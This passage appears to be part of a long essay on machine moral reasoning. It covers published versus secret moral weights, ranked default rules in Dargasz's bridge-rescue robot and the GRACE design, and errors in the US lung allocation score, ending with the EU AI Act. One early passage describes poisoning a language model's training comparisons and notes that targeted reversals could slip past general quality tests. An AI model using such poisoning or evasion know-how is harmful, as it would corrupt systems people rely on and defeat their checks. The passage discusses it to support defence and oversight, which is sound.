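If a hospital publishes its weights, anyone with the facts of a case can recalculate the decision, and a patient's lawyer can object that having dependents counts too much. Publication also makes it hard to hide a change to the weights or a reason listed three times. But patients can also use the published weights to work out which claims would help their case.

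Some evidence suggests that obscure rules protect a system from manipulation. Participants in Puppe and Rollmann's study exploited an averaging rule when the best strategy was obvious, but failed to find strategies that were hard to work out. However, they had only a few rounds to practise, and a transplant centre that deals with the same rules for years has much longer to find such strategies.

The weights are also hard to keep secret. The method that infers a person's weights from their choices works just as well on a hospital's choices, so anyone who sees enough decisions, together with the patients' descriptions, can estimate the weights. A large transplant centre may see hundreds of decisions, but a patient usually sees one. Secrecy would therefore hide the weights more effectively from patients, who have the strongest claim to know them, than from the institutions best placed to exploit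 them.

It is usually better to publish the weights and put the effort into checking the facts. A blood test from an independent laboratory is much harder to manipulate than a patient's own account of their family. But a designer who keeps only the features that others can verify may lose some that matter morally, such as how much a patient is suffering. For such features, a hospital may have to choose between tolerating some false claims and ignoring something important.

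In an opaque model such as the neural network Delphi, no single number represents promises, so an intruder can't look up that number and lower it. The intruder can still add or alter training examples, and these changes are harder to find afterwards. Luo and colleagues also tried their defence on a small language model trained on about 20,000 comparisons, of which they had reversed 10% to 30% at random. The defence flagged only about 30% of the reversed comparisons, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. The much better detection rate mentioned earlier came from a simulated weighted sum with clear-cut reversals, so the two results aren't quite comparable.

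The damage in that experiment was easy to see. With 30% of the comparisons reversed and no defence, the model's answers beat those of a model trained on the original labels only 34.5% of the time, when equal quality would have given 50%. But the reversals were spread across every subject. If somebody reversed only the comparisons that involve one group of patients, a test of general quality might show almost no damage. In a weighted sum, by contrast, the same interference would have to change the weight of some named feature, and a reviewer could find that change and ask why it was made.

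## Ranking reasons instead of numbering them

Some of the failures described so far would remain without numerical weights. A list of reasons can still be incomplete, a case description can leave out a fact, and a judge can be careless or dishonest. Other failures come from the numbers. A weight of 100 can fit the training cases as well as a weight of 2, a second decimal place can break a tie, and enough opposing reasons defeat any finite weight. One way to avoid these failures is to record only which reasons take priority over which others.

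### Rules that give way to stronger rules

The philosopher John Horty's 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults* develops a theory that ranks reasons using default rules. A default rule leads from a fact to a conclusion that holds unless something stronger opposes it. For example, "it is a bird" leads to "it flies" until we learn that the bird is a penguin. For Horty, a reason is the fact that such a rule starts from. A priority order ranks the rules by strength, but it can leave some pairs unranked.

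To reach a verdict, we look for an acceptable set of rules to act on. Such a set contains every rule that passes three tests, and no others:

- The fact in its "if" part holds.
- The conclusions of the rules in the set do not exclude its conclusion.
- No stronger rule that applies to the case has an incompatible conclusion.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) applies this to a simulated robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If the robot collides with somebody on the bridge, it may push them into dangerous water. Other people fall in from the shore and drown unless the robot pulls them out. Under a bridge rule, if somebody is on the bridge, the robot must not push them off. Under a rescue rule, if somebody is in the water, the robot must rescue them as fast as possible.

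Usually the robot can follow both rules. But suppose a person on the bridge blocks the shortest way to someone who is drowning. Without a ranking, the bridge rule and the rescue rule are each an acceptable set on their own, so the robot picks one at random to avoid freezing. If the rescue rule ranks higher by any amount, it defeats the bridge rule, and the robot must go to the rescue.

### Learning from single corrections

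Courts offer a model for learning priorities case by case. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) formally sets out Horty's account of precedent, in which a decided case records the facts on both sides, the outcome and the reason for it. The reason consists of facts favouring the winner that the judge considered sufficient to outweigh all the facts on the other side. Suppose a court finds for a tenant because the landlord ignored a leak, although the tenant paid late and never complained in writing. The decision ranks the ignored leak above the tenant's two failings combined.

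In 2022 Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed that machines could acquire norms piecemeal in a similar way. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto 2023) presented this as a hybrid approach to acquiring and representing normative knowledge. In 2024 Kevin Baum, Dargasz and three colleagues described a design for reinforcement-learning agents, and Dargasz then built a first version.

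Dargasz's robot starts without any moral rules. When it acts wrongly, a "moral judge" names the duty it should have followed and the fact that gave rise to that duty. The program adds this pair as a rule if it is new, and ranks it above every rule the robot was acting on. For example, if the robot spares the person on the bridge while somebody else drowns, the judge says that it should have gone to the rescue because somebody was in the water. The rescue rule then ranks above the bridge rule.

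Anyone can look up what such a correction changed, whereas a new training case for a weighted sum may shift many weights at once. But a correction can rank rules that the judge never compared. Suppose the robot makes a noise while following the bridge rule, and the judge says it should have been quiet because people are asleep nearby. The program ranks the new rule about noise above the bridge rule, although the two did not conflict. If the robot later has to choose between sounding its horn and pushing somebody off the bridge, it will push the person. Ranking a new rule only above rules it conflicts with would avoid this.

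Contradictory corrections are a more serious problem. Suppose a second judge sees the robot push somebody during a rescue and says it should not have. The update rule that Dargasz describes adds the ranking implied by this correction without removing the old one, so each rule now ranks above the other. The next time they conflict, each defeats the other, so no duty remains and the robot carries on with its delivery as if nobody were on the bridge or in the water. Repeating either correction doesn't help, because the robot is no longer acting on any rule the program could rank lower.

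Dargasz's experiments could not reveal this problem because the judge was a program with fixed rules. People do contradict themselves, as the repeated kidney choices showed, so a robot that learned from them would need a way to withdraw a ranking.

### What happened on the bridge

The simulated world was a seven-by-seven grid. Dargasz trained one neural network to deliver the package, one to rescue people and one to predict whether a step would push somebody off the bridge. The ranked rules determined which network controlled the robot and which steps the robot had to avoid.

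For comparison, Dargasz trained another robot with a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. This robot received points for delivering, for rescuing and for not pushing anyone, all added into one reward. The moral points carried enough weight that the robot could never increase its reward by neglecting a moral duty in order to deliver the package. The table shows the results of 1,000 test runs for each robot.

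| Result | Ranked rules | Single reward |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which somebody was in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

All 44 pushes happened when the two rules conflicted, and the judge had taught the robot to put the rescue first in those cases. In the same situation, the rival waited one step for the person on the bridge to move and still reached the drowning person in time. It had also learned where the person on the shore always fell in, and it went there early to wait.

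The rival did better, carrying out every rescue without pushing anyone. Dargasz replies that the rival relied on a fixed drowning time and place, which a robot in the real world could not know. That is a reasonable concern, but the experiment doesn't show that ranked rules cope better with an unpredictable world. The rival's training method cannot handle random events, and Dargasz did not test one that can, leaving that comparison to future work.

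Dargasz tested the ranked rules in a random world, where a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person in. Each run started in the middle of the conflict. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot completed 761 rescues in 1,000 runs and pushed people in 456 times. When the chance of drowning was 30%, it completed only 413 rescues and pushed people in 450 times. The ranking didn't account for how likely a rescue was to succeed. Dargasz sees some advantage in this, because a morally trivial change from 10% to 11% can't reverse the robot's priorities. But he accepts that a large change perhaps should.

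The experiment also shows how much the robot's behavior depends on the judge who teaches it. The robot learned to push a bystander into dangerous water if that was the fastest way to reach a drowning person. Dargasz considers this defensible if the judge doesn't know how long the drowning person has or how likely a collision is to push someone in. Anyone who thinks that causing harm is worse than allowing it may well disagree.

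A robot can have the ranking its judge wants and still fail to act on it. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the robot rescued somebody in only 99 of 396 runs because its rescue network still steered it to the old spot. The rival did worse after the same kind of change, with 61 rescues in 791 runs. Training a new rescue network was enough to repair the robot with ranked rules, while the rival needed a new weight and complete retraining. In another test, the person who had been blocking one bridge stood on the other. The robot with ranked rules pushed people off 438 times in 1,000 runs without detecting any conflict, because its collision network had learned only the old position.

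### GRACE: a moral module around another system

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) extend the design to other AI systems, including language models. GRACE keeps moral reasoning separate from the pursuit of the system's ordinary goals. A moral module applies ranked rules to the situation and lists the permissible kinds of action. The original AI system then uses this list to choose a specific action, and a guard blocks the action if it isn't a permissible kind. A moral advisor, either one person or a committee, corrects the rules.

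Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-ranking rule to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The message reveals where the patient will be, which triggers only the privacy rule, so the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module then adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the privacy rule.

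The patient then sends a similar message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule defeats privacy again, but nobody has ranked it against the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the risk or respecting the request, and leaves the choice to the language model. Jahn and colleagues see this as a chance for the model to estimate how great the danger is. But the hardest decision in the example then falls to the part of the system whose reasoning is most difficult to inspect. The advisor can rank the two rules afterwards, but this helps only later patients.

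The guard has an easier task. If the model decides to report the risk by telephone, the guard can check that the call is to an emergency number.

This walk-through is not an experiment, but Jahn and colleagues cite two small implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that the design is feasible. They are still developing the full version and plan to measure how much the moral module reduces the system's ordinary performance, how reliably it keeps to the rules and how well it learns from human advisors.

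### Where rankings do better than sums, and where they do worse

Rankings can produce some verdicts that single totals cannot, such as Tucker's verdicts in the Café or Kid case. Suppose there are unranked rules to keep your promise to go to the café, to save the child and to stay out of the fire. You can go to the café and stay out of the fire, but saving the child rules out both. The acceptable sets are therefore saving the child, or going to the café and staying out of the fire. You may do either, but you may not stand and watch. If the café is not an option, you may save the child or stand by. If saving the child is not an option, you must go to the café.

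Ranking the reasons also works for three trapped children, each with a separate rescue rule. If the café is not an option, the only acceptable choices are saving all three and staying out, so you may not go in and save just two. Adding up weights, even with a tolerance for near-ties, could not produce this result. The ranking doesn't fully match Tucker's account, though. Its rule about the fire would make it a duty to stay out of an empty burning building, while for Tucker, avoiding burns justifies staying out but never requires it.

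Rules can also refer to combinations of facts. In the bomb case, a rule to stay calm if both villains get through can rank above the two rules to panic if either one does. A prohibition is absolute if it ranks above every rule that could conflict with it.

When reasons are ranked, many weak ones cannot defeat a strong one simply by adding up. Suppose that keeping a promise to meet a friend ranks above doing a small favour, and that ten neighbours need favours at the same time. The promise defeats each of the ten reasons for doing a favour separately, so it defeats them all, and it would also defeat a thousand. In a weighted sum where the promise has a weight of 2 and each favour 0.3, seven favours would outweigh it.

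A designer could add a rule for several neighbours together and rank it above the promise. But ten different reasons form 1,013 combinations of two or more, any of which might need its own rule. Precedents partly solve this problem because they rank groups of facts. A fact that has outweighed each of two others in separate cases can still be outweighed by the two together, but the court learns this only when such a case arises.

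Rankings are also no better at finding compromises. If your friend and your sister each have a claim to your whole afternoon, splitting it satisfies neither claim. Ranking also takes work, since 50 rules form 1,225 pairs. Some pairs will never conflict, and some rankings follow from others, but Dargasz's robot decides any unranked conflict at random.

### A single reward and different kinds of reasons

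Knoks and Slavkovik object that a single reward number leaves out the different kinds of reasons. They also discuss "Cake or Death", a deliberately odd problem by Abel and colleagues, in which a program hasn't been told whether the ethical act is baking a cake for three people or killing them. It earns 1 point for baking if that is ethical, and 3 points for killing if that is. The policy with the highest expected score is to ask which act is ethical and then do it. If the answer is killing, the program kills three people, which is right by its only standard.

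Dargasz's experiments show another problem with using a single number. To put moral duties ahead of the delivery, the rival's moral points needed a weight of 0.53 if the robot always started in the same place, but 3.56 if it could be anywhere on the grid. The second weight was higher because the robot might be one step from its goal when it had to turn back for a rescue. The moral priority was the same in both cases, so the weight depended on the robot's position as well as the importance of the duty.

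Combining rankings with numbers might preserve some advantages of both. Knoks and Slavkovik review three reward-based designs, and the closest to their own view is a more recent system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which has a separate reward for each value and ranks the values. The program maximises the reward for the highest value first, then the next, and so on. This leaves room for different kinds of reasons, but even the smallest gain in a higher value takes priority over any gain in a lower one. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the order is the same in every situation, although a child's welfare may matter more than a promise in one case and less in another. This objection also applies to the fixed ranking in Dargasz's robot.

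In one version of Horty's theory, the ranking can change because some rules have conclusions about which other rules are stronger. Dargasz proposes using this to take probabilities into account, but has not tested it. The bridge rule would rank higher if the robot could avoid pushing anyone and the rescue would still have an expected score above some threshold. Otherwise the rescue rule would rank higher. Because the threshold has moral consequences, Dargasz wants the judge to set it, not the programmer, and it would at least be stated openly in a rule.

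A small calculation suggests that the proposal needs revision. Suppose the drowning person is four steps away, and the robot can either push past the person on the bridge or wait one step. The table shows the chance of reaching the drowning person in time.

| Chance of drowning at each step | Push past now | Wait one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 59% |
| 30% | 24% | 17% |

With a threshold of 50%, the robot waits in the first case and pushes past in the second, where the rescue will probably fail anyway. Yet pushing past raises the chance of a rescue by about 7 percentage points in both cases. A rule based on this increase would treat them alike, but someone would have to decide how many percentage points justify pushing a person into the water.

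## Putting such systems to use

A score that ranks patients for a scarce organ is the closest thing in daily use to a program that weighs moral reasons. Under a federal contract, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for distributing organs in the United States. Since March 9, 2023, it has ranked patients waiting for a lung by adding up points for nine features, to a maximum of 100. The patient with the highest total is offered the lung first.

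This score trades off considerations of different moral kinds at fixed rates, such as the urgency of a patient's need and the cost of a flight. It is not an artificial moral agent, and a committee chose its weights instead of having a program learn them. But the committee consulted people's choices between pairs of considerations and tested its weights on simulated cases, as the designers of learned systems do, so its mistakes in these steps are relevant to those designers.

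OPTN can count transplants and deaths, but nobody can count how often a program was right to break a promise, so a faulty moral program might run for much longer before anyone noticed.

### How the committee chose the weights

The committee started from the weights implicit in past practice. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) inferred these in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, using records of how the old rules had ranked patients. Distance from the donor received 81% of the total weight. But a weight means little without the range of the feature it multiplies. Alcorn (2020) explains in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* that the 81% comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, the share was far smaller, though still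 the largest.

OPTN then asked the public to compare goals in pairs, such as helping the most urgent patients and helping children. In Alcorn's exercise, 196 people rated the pairs on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). About 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients. Those who finished in one sitting took eight minutes on average. The groups disagreed sharply on some points. For example, staff of the organisations that recover and place organs ranked priority for past living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last.

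According to a briefing paper by OPTN (2021), the public favoured a weight of about 12% for past living donors, but the committee chose 5% because such patients rarely need a lung and any extra weight would have to be taken from other factors. The paper also states that the public wanted survival on the waiting list and survival after a transplant to make up about a quarter of the score each. In Alcorn's table, where six groups of participants count equally, the figures are 18% and 19%.

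Simulations helped the committee choose the weights. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, compared six sets of weights on the waiting list of 2018 and 2019. They predicted 435 deaths among waiting patients under the old rules, 260 under the weights OPTN later adopted, and 231 if waiting-list survival counted twice as much as survival after a transplant. The committee preferred equal weights because its modelling predicted that they would give the best combined survival before and after transplant. The simulation could estimate the deaths, but the committee still had to decide how to weigh a death on the waiting list against a death after surgery.

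### A weight of 5 that was worth less than half a point

Patients with type O blood can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors. Patients with other blood types can use those lungs too, so type O patients face more competition for fewer organs. The committee gave blood type a weight of 5 to make up for this.

Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, sets out how OPTN turned that weight into points. If x is the share of donors a patient cannot use, the original formula amounts to

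points = 5 × (100^x − 1) ÷ 99

A patient would get all 5 points only if no donor were compatible. For type O, x is about 0.5, which gives 0.455 points.

| Patient's blood type | Donors the patient cannot use | Original points | Points after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.4550 | 5.0000 |
| B | 38% | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 14% | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In practice, blood type could never separate two patients by even half a point, although anyone reading the list of weights would have thought it could decide 5 points out of 100.

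The committee had considered giving blood type more weight, but the simulation suggested that type O patients would already do better under the new score. Valapour and colleagues predicted that the transplant rate for type O patients would rise from 1.54 to between 1.84 and 1.93 transplants per patient-year. The prediction was wrong because the simulation let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. The live system removes incompatible patients before it compares scores, much like the filters that remove forbidden options before any weighing.

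In the published simulation results, type O patients received just over 51% of the transplants, which was a sign of the error. Only about 50% of lung donors in 2019 had type O blood, so type O patients could hardly have reached that share even if they had received every type O lung. Before the new score was introduced, about 14% of those lungs went to other patients. The simulation report dates from May 2021, and the error remained after both a public consultation and peer review.

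### Finding the fault and correcting it

In the first three months under the new score, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while they rose for every other blood type. Type O patients still made up about half of the people waiting, but their share of transplants dropped from 45.8% to 35.4%.

OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* reports that the overall transplant rate rose and that the death rate on the waiting list, which includes patients removed because they had become too sick, fell by 29%. An average over all patients would have hidden the harm, but the committee had decided before the launch to count transplants by blood type.

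The committee received these counts on July 13, 2023, and the registry that had run the simulation found its error the same month. OPTN held a two-week public consultation and introduced the corrected points on September 27, 76 days after the monitoring report and 202 days after the launch.

Estimates of the harm differ widely. In *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients*, Pratt (2024) reports that OPTN put the loss at roughly 35 transplants in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team calculated that type O patients had probably lost 138. In *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the corrected points had applied from the start, type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants (range 35 to 81) and about five fewer would have died. Total deaths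 would have stayed the same, because other patients would have received fewer lungs.

Lyden and colleagues work with the registry that made the original error, but their choice of comparison matters more than this affiliation. They measure the loss against the corrected score, which still left type O patients at a disadvantage. Type O patients received transplants at 0.40 times the rate of otherwise similar type A patients before the correction, and at 0.52 times that same pre-correction type A rate afterwards. Someone who thinks the two groups should receive transplants at equal rates would estimate a greater harm.

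Patients with type O blood have remained at a disadvantage. OPTN (2025) records an October 2025 committee meeting at which two years of data showed that patients of every blood type had benefited from the new system, but those with type O had benefited least. Simulations suggested that giving blood type more weight would narrow the gap without increasing total deaths or the distance lungs travel. The committee planned to change how the score treats blood type.

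The next change to the score had the opposite effect. On November 20, 2025, OPTN's board voted to raise the weight of placement efficiency, which rewards a short distance between donor and patient, from 10% to 15%. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, every other weight shrank in proportion, so the maximum for blood type fell from 5 points to 4.7222. The maximum for distance therefore rose from twice the maximum for blood type to 3.2 times.

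The board used an emergency procedure, so the public could comment only after the change took effect. An anonymous commenter on OPTN's page says this happened on May 7, 2026. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' organisation, reports that OPTN's own lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. RT, a trade magazine for respiratory therapists, describes a modelling study in which the new weight may displace nearly 24% of the highest-priority patients. In July 2026, transplant hospitals and patients were still asking OPTN to reverse the change.

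### The British liver score

The United Kingdom introduced its Transplant Benefit Score for livers in March 2018. The score is a patient's estimated survival time over the next five years with a transplant, minus the estimate without one. The five-year limit has a similar effect to a table of moral weights, though the score doesn't include one.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, while a 60-year-old would live 1.5 without and 4 with. A score that counts only those five years favours the older patient, who gains 2.5 years rather than 1.8, even if the younger one could expect to live another 40. These figures are invented, but Attia and colleagues found a bias of this kind in *Effect of Recipient Age on Prioritisation for Liver Transplantation in the UK* (2024). The score they studied favours older patients because it predicts that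 the benefit of a transplant grows with age. One can defend a five-year limit by arguing that longer predictions are unreliable, but setting the limit is still a decision to ignore any benefit after year five.

In *Implausible Algorithm Output in UK Liver Transplantation Allocation Scheme* (2023), Attia and colleagues reported that the formula could predict longer survival for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Cancer could therefore lower a patient's priority, because a patient who seems likely to survive without a transplant has less to gain from one. The formula probably made this prediction because the cancer patients in the historical data had healthier livers in other respects.

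Outside researchers published this criticism five years after the launch. OPTN's monitoring revealed the problem with type O in just four months, partly because someone had already chosen the right groups to count.

### Testing the weights before anyone relies on them

Designers can find a weight that has almost no effect by calculating how much it would have to change to reverse a decision. Suppose a type A patient leads a type O patient by 3 points on everything except blood type, and a type O lung becomes available. Under the original formula, the type A patient wins by about 2.6 points. The committee would have had to raise the weight of blood type from 5 to about 37 to reverse that decision. With the corrected points, the type O patient wins by 1.7, and the weight could fall to 3.2 before the decision changed. A table of such figures for typical pairs of patients would have shown the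 problem before launch.

This test would not have found the error in the simulation. Finding it required comparing the simulation with a fact that has to be true, such as that type O patients cannot receive more lungs than type O donors provide. A designer of a moral program could write similar tests. For example, if a release cancels a promise, adding a release should never strengthen the requirement to keep the promise.

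The designer should also prepare to check errors by group, and should choose the groups before the system goes into use. The groups should include anyone whose cases depend on a weight that the training data barely constrain.

### When the totals are nearly equal

A program should not present its answer as settled when the margin is small. In lung allocation, though, tiny differences in score can decide which patient ranks higher. The previous score had 16 decimal places, and the only four ties between 2006 and 2020 were between duplicate entries for the same patient. The new score has four decimal places, so one patient can still rank above another by 0.0001 points. The committee wanted to avoid giving weight to meaningless differences, but it also wanted enough decimal places to avoid most ties.

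A hospital cannot leave a donated lung unused while people debate a close call, so a system that makes no choice in close cases needs a fallback. One option is to treat every patient within, say, half a point of the highest total as tied, and choose the one who has waited longest. OPTN already uses waiting time to break exact ties. The people accountable for the system should set that margin based on the uncertainty in the weights and the predictions.

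Counting every option within a fixed distance of the highest total as a finalist gives a definite list. Pairwise ties can leave the list unclear, because A and C can be almost a full point apart even when each is within half a point of B.

For decisions that can wait, the program should hand close cases to a person and show the reasons on both sides. Dickerson and colleagues warn that if a model always returns one dominant answer, that answer can look authoritative even when several are morally plausible. Showing the total weight on each side, and how uncertain each total is, would reduce that risk.

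### Changing the weights, and appealing against them

A log of the date, reason and approver for every change to the weights would make secret edits much harder. Someone other than the person proposing a change should approve it, after recalculating past cases to see which verdicts would have been different.

The lung score shows the limits of this safeguard. Anyone can see what changed in 2026, to four decimal places, and OPTN published the board's vote. The dispute is about whether the board should have been able to overrule its expert committee without first consulting the public. In comments published by AST (2021), a professional society had asked whether changes to the weights would go through the normal public consultation. Rules for changing weights are easier to agree on before anyone knows which patients the next change will favour.

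An appeal can correct a score that misses something about one patient. Under the lung system, the patient's hospital can ask a review board for extra points. Nine reviewers, chosen at random and never from the patient's hospital, vote within five days. Appeals against reviewers' earlier refusals succeeded in 24 of 60 cases between 2005 and 2021. But a patient has no appeal unless the hospital requests one.

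Individual appeals also did little about the fault that affected type O patients as a group. By mid-August 2023, only 16 patients had approved exceptions for biological disadvantages of any kind. Lyden and colleagues count 1,371 adults with type O blood who were waiting at some point before the correction. A system therefore needs a way for patients' groups or outside researchers to challenge a weight, in addition to appeals about single cases.

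The number of appeals can still serve as a warning. The number of registrations with an exception request rose from 38 to 120 in the first three months of the new score, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. The rise had several possible causes, including the change of system itself, but a sudden increase is a good reason to look at who is requesting exceptions and why.

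Correcting a weight does not compensate the people who have already lost out. American kidney programmes had used a race-based equation that delayed Black patients' access to the waiting list. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time under a 2023 policy. The study it describes associates the policy with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. To offer a similar remedy, an institution has to keep the inputs, weights and result for every past case.

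### Do people overrule the score?

Hospitals almost never used their formal power to overrule the old lung score. If a review board refused a hospital's request to raise a patient's priority, the hospital could list the patient at the higher priority anyway while it appealed. Hospitals did this 11 times between 2005 and 2017 and then not at all, and the designers of the new score removed the option.

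The people who place organs sometimes depart informally from the ranking and offer a lung to someone further down the list, which OPTN calls allocation out of sequence. At the committee meeting in October 2025, a federal official said this had increased when the new score was introduced, especially where travel had become longer and more complicated. A month later, the board cited this as its reason for giving distance more weight.

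Most of these departures do not seem to be moral disagreements with the score. A representative of one organ procurement organisation said the organisation had placed five lungs out of sequence that year. In four cases, a deadline set by the donor's family or hospital left too little time to follow the list, and in the fifth, a hospital declined the lung late. One organisation's experience is weak evidence about the whole country, but the federal official conceded that the national information on reasons for departures is poor.

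Human discretion can also add to a disadvantage. When organisations followed the ranking, 87% of type O donors' lungs went to type O patients, compared with 78% when they departed from it. The difference may come from logistics, but it disadvantages type O patients whatever its cause.

A human decision-maker needs the time, information and authority to disagree with a moral program's recommendation. American transplant hospitals may decline an organ offered to their patient, but they can't choose who receives it instead, because it goes to the next person on the list. The person in charge of a decision that a moral program advises on should be able to select any permissible option, and should record a reason for departing from the recommendation. Supervisors can then look for patterns, including a person who never disagrees.

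The lung records cannot show whether doctors would notice and reject a morally bad recommendation. A hospital could test this by mixing known errors into practice cases and counting how many the staff catch. Without such a test, having a human approve every verdict may add little protection.

### Who answers for the decision

Institutions can use a score to deflect blame for a decision. A hospital can tell a patient that somebody else scored higher under the formula, its managers can say that a national committee set the weights, and the committee can say that it relied on a simulation. All these statements could be true while nobody accepts responsibility for the result.

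Human decisions made without such systems may be no better. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the patients' records, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Ethics committees have more time, but rarely enough to review everything, and they may listen to some members more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that a system built on morally relevant features could avoid some of these errors. They add that when lives are at stake, people deserve to know why an AI decided against them.

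An explicit weight is easier to challenge than a surgeon's unspoken preference. A type O patient could look up the 0.455 points and ask why they were so few. The patients and hospitals who objected in 2026 knew exactly which weights had fallen, by how much, and whom to argue with. They could not have objected in such detail to a decision that someone made half asleep and never explained. They have not yet won the argument.

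Publishing the weights is not enough, because the worst error in the lung score was in the simulation behind them. OPTN disclosed that error in its August 2023 proposal, but the American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained that the later six-month report had buried it in the middle, "hidden in plain sight". OPTN also refused to release its full analysis of the cause, saying that confidentiality encourages people to speak candidly. That is a reasonable argument for protecting individual witnesses, but not for withholding the technical findings, which other designers need in order to avoid the same mistake.

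An institution that uses learned weights should name the people who approved the list of reasons, the training cases and the weights, and publish the tests they relied on. It should also accept that it made the decision, whether or not staff followed the program's advice.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes some of these safeguards legal duties for high-risk systems. These include systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential services, such as healthcare, and systems that triage emergency patients. AI in medical devices can also count as high-risk if the device needs an independent safety assessment. The Act does not mention organ allocation by name.

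The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A score whose weights a committee chose by hand may therefore fall outside the Act, while a program that learned similar weights from judged cases would probably fall within it, even though a bad weight would affect patients in the same way in both cases.

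Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state a system's accuracy and how it was measured, make the system resilient to errors, and guard against attacks such as tampering with the training data. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. A provider could truthfully report that a program gets 95% of verdicts right without mentioning that all the errors affect one group, although other articles require providers to examine their data for bias.

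Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, which would help with appeals and later corrections.

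These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
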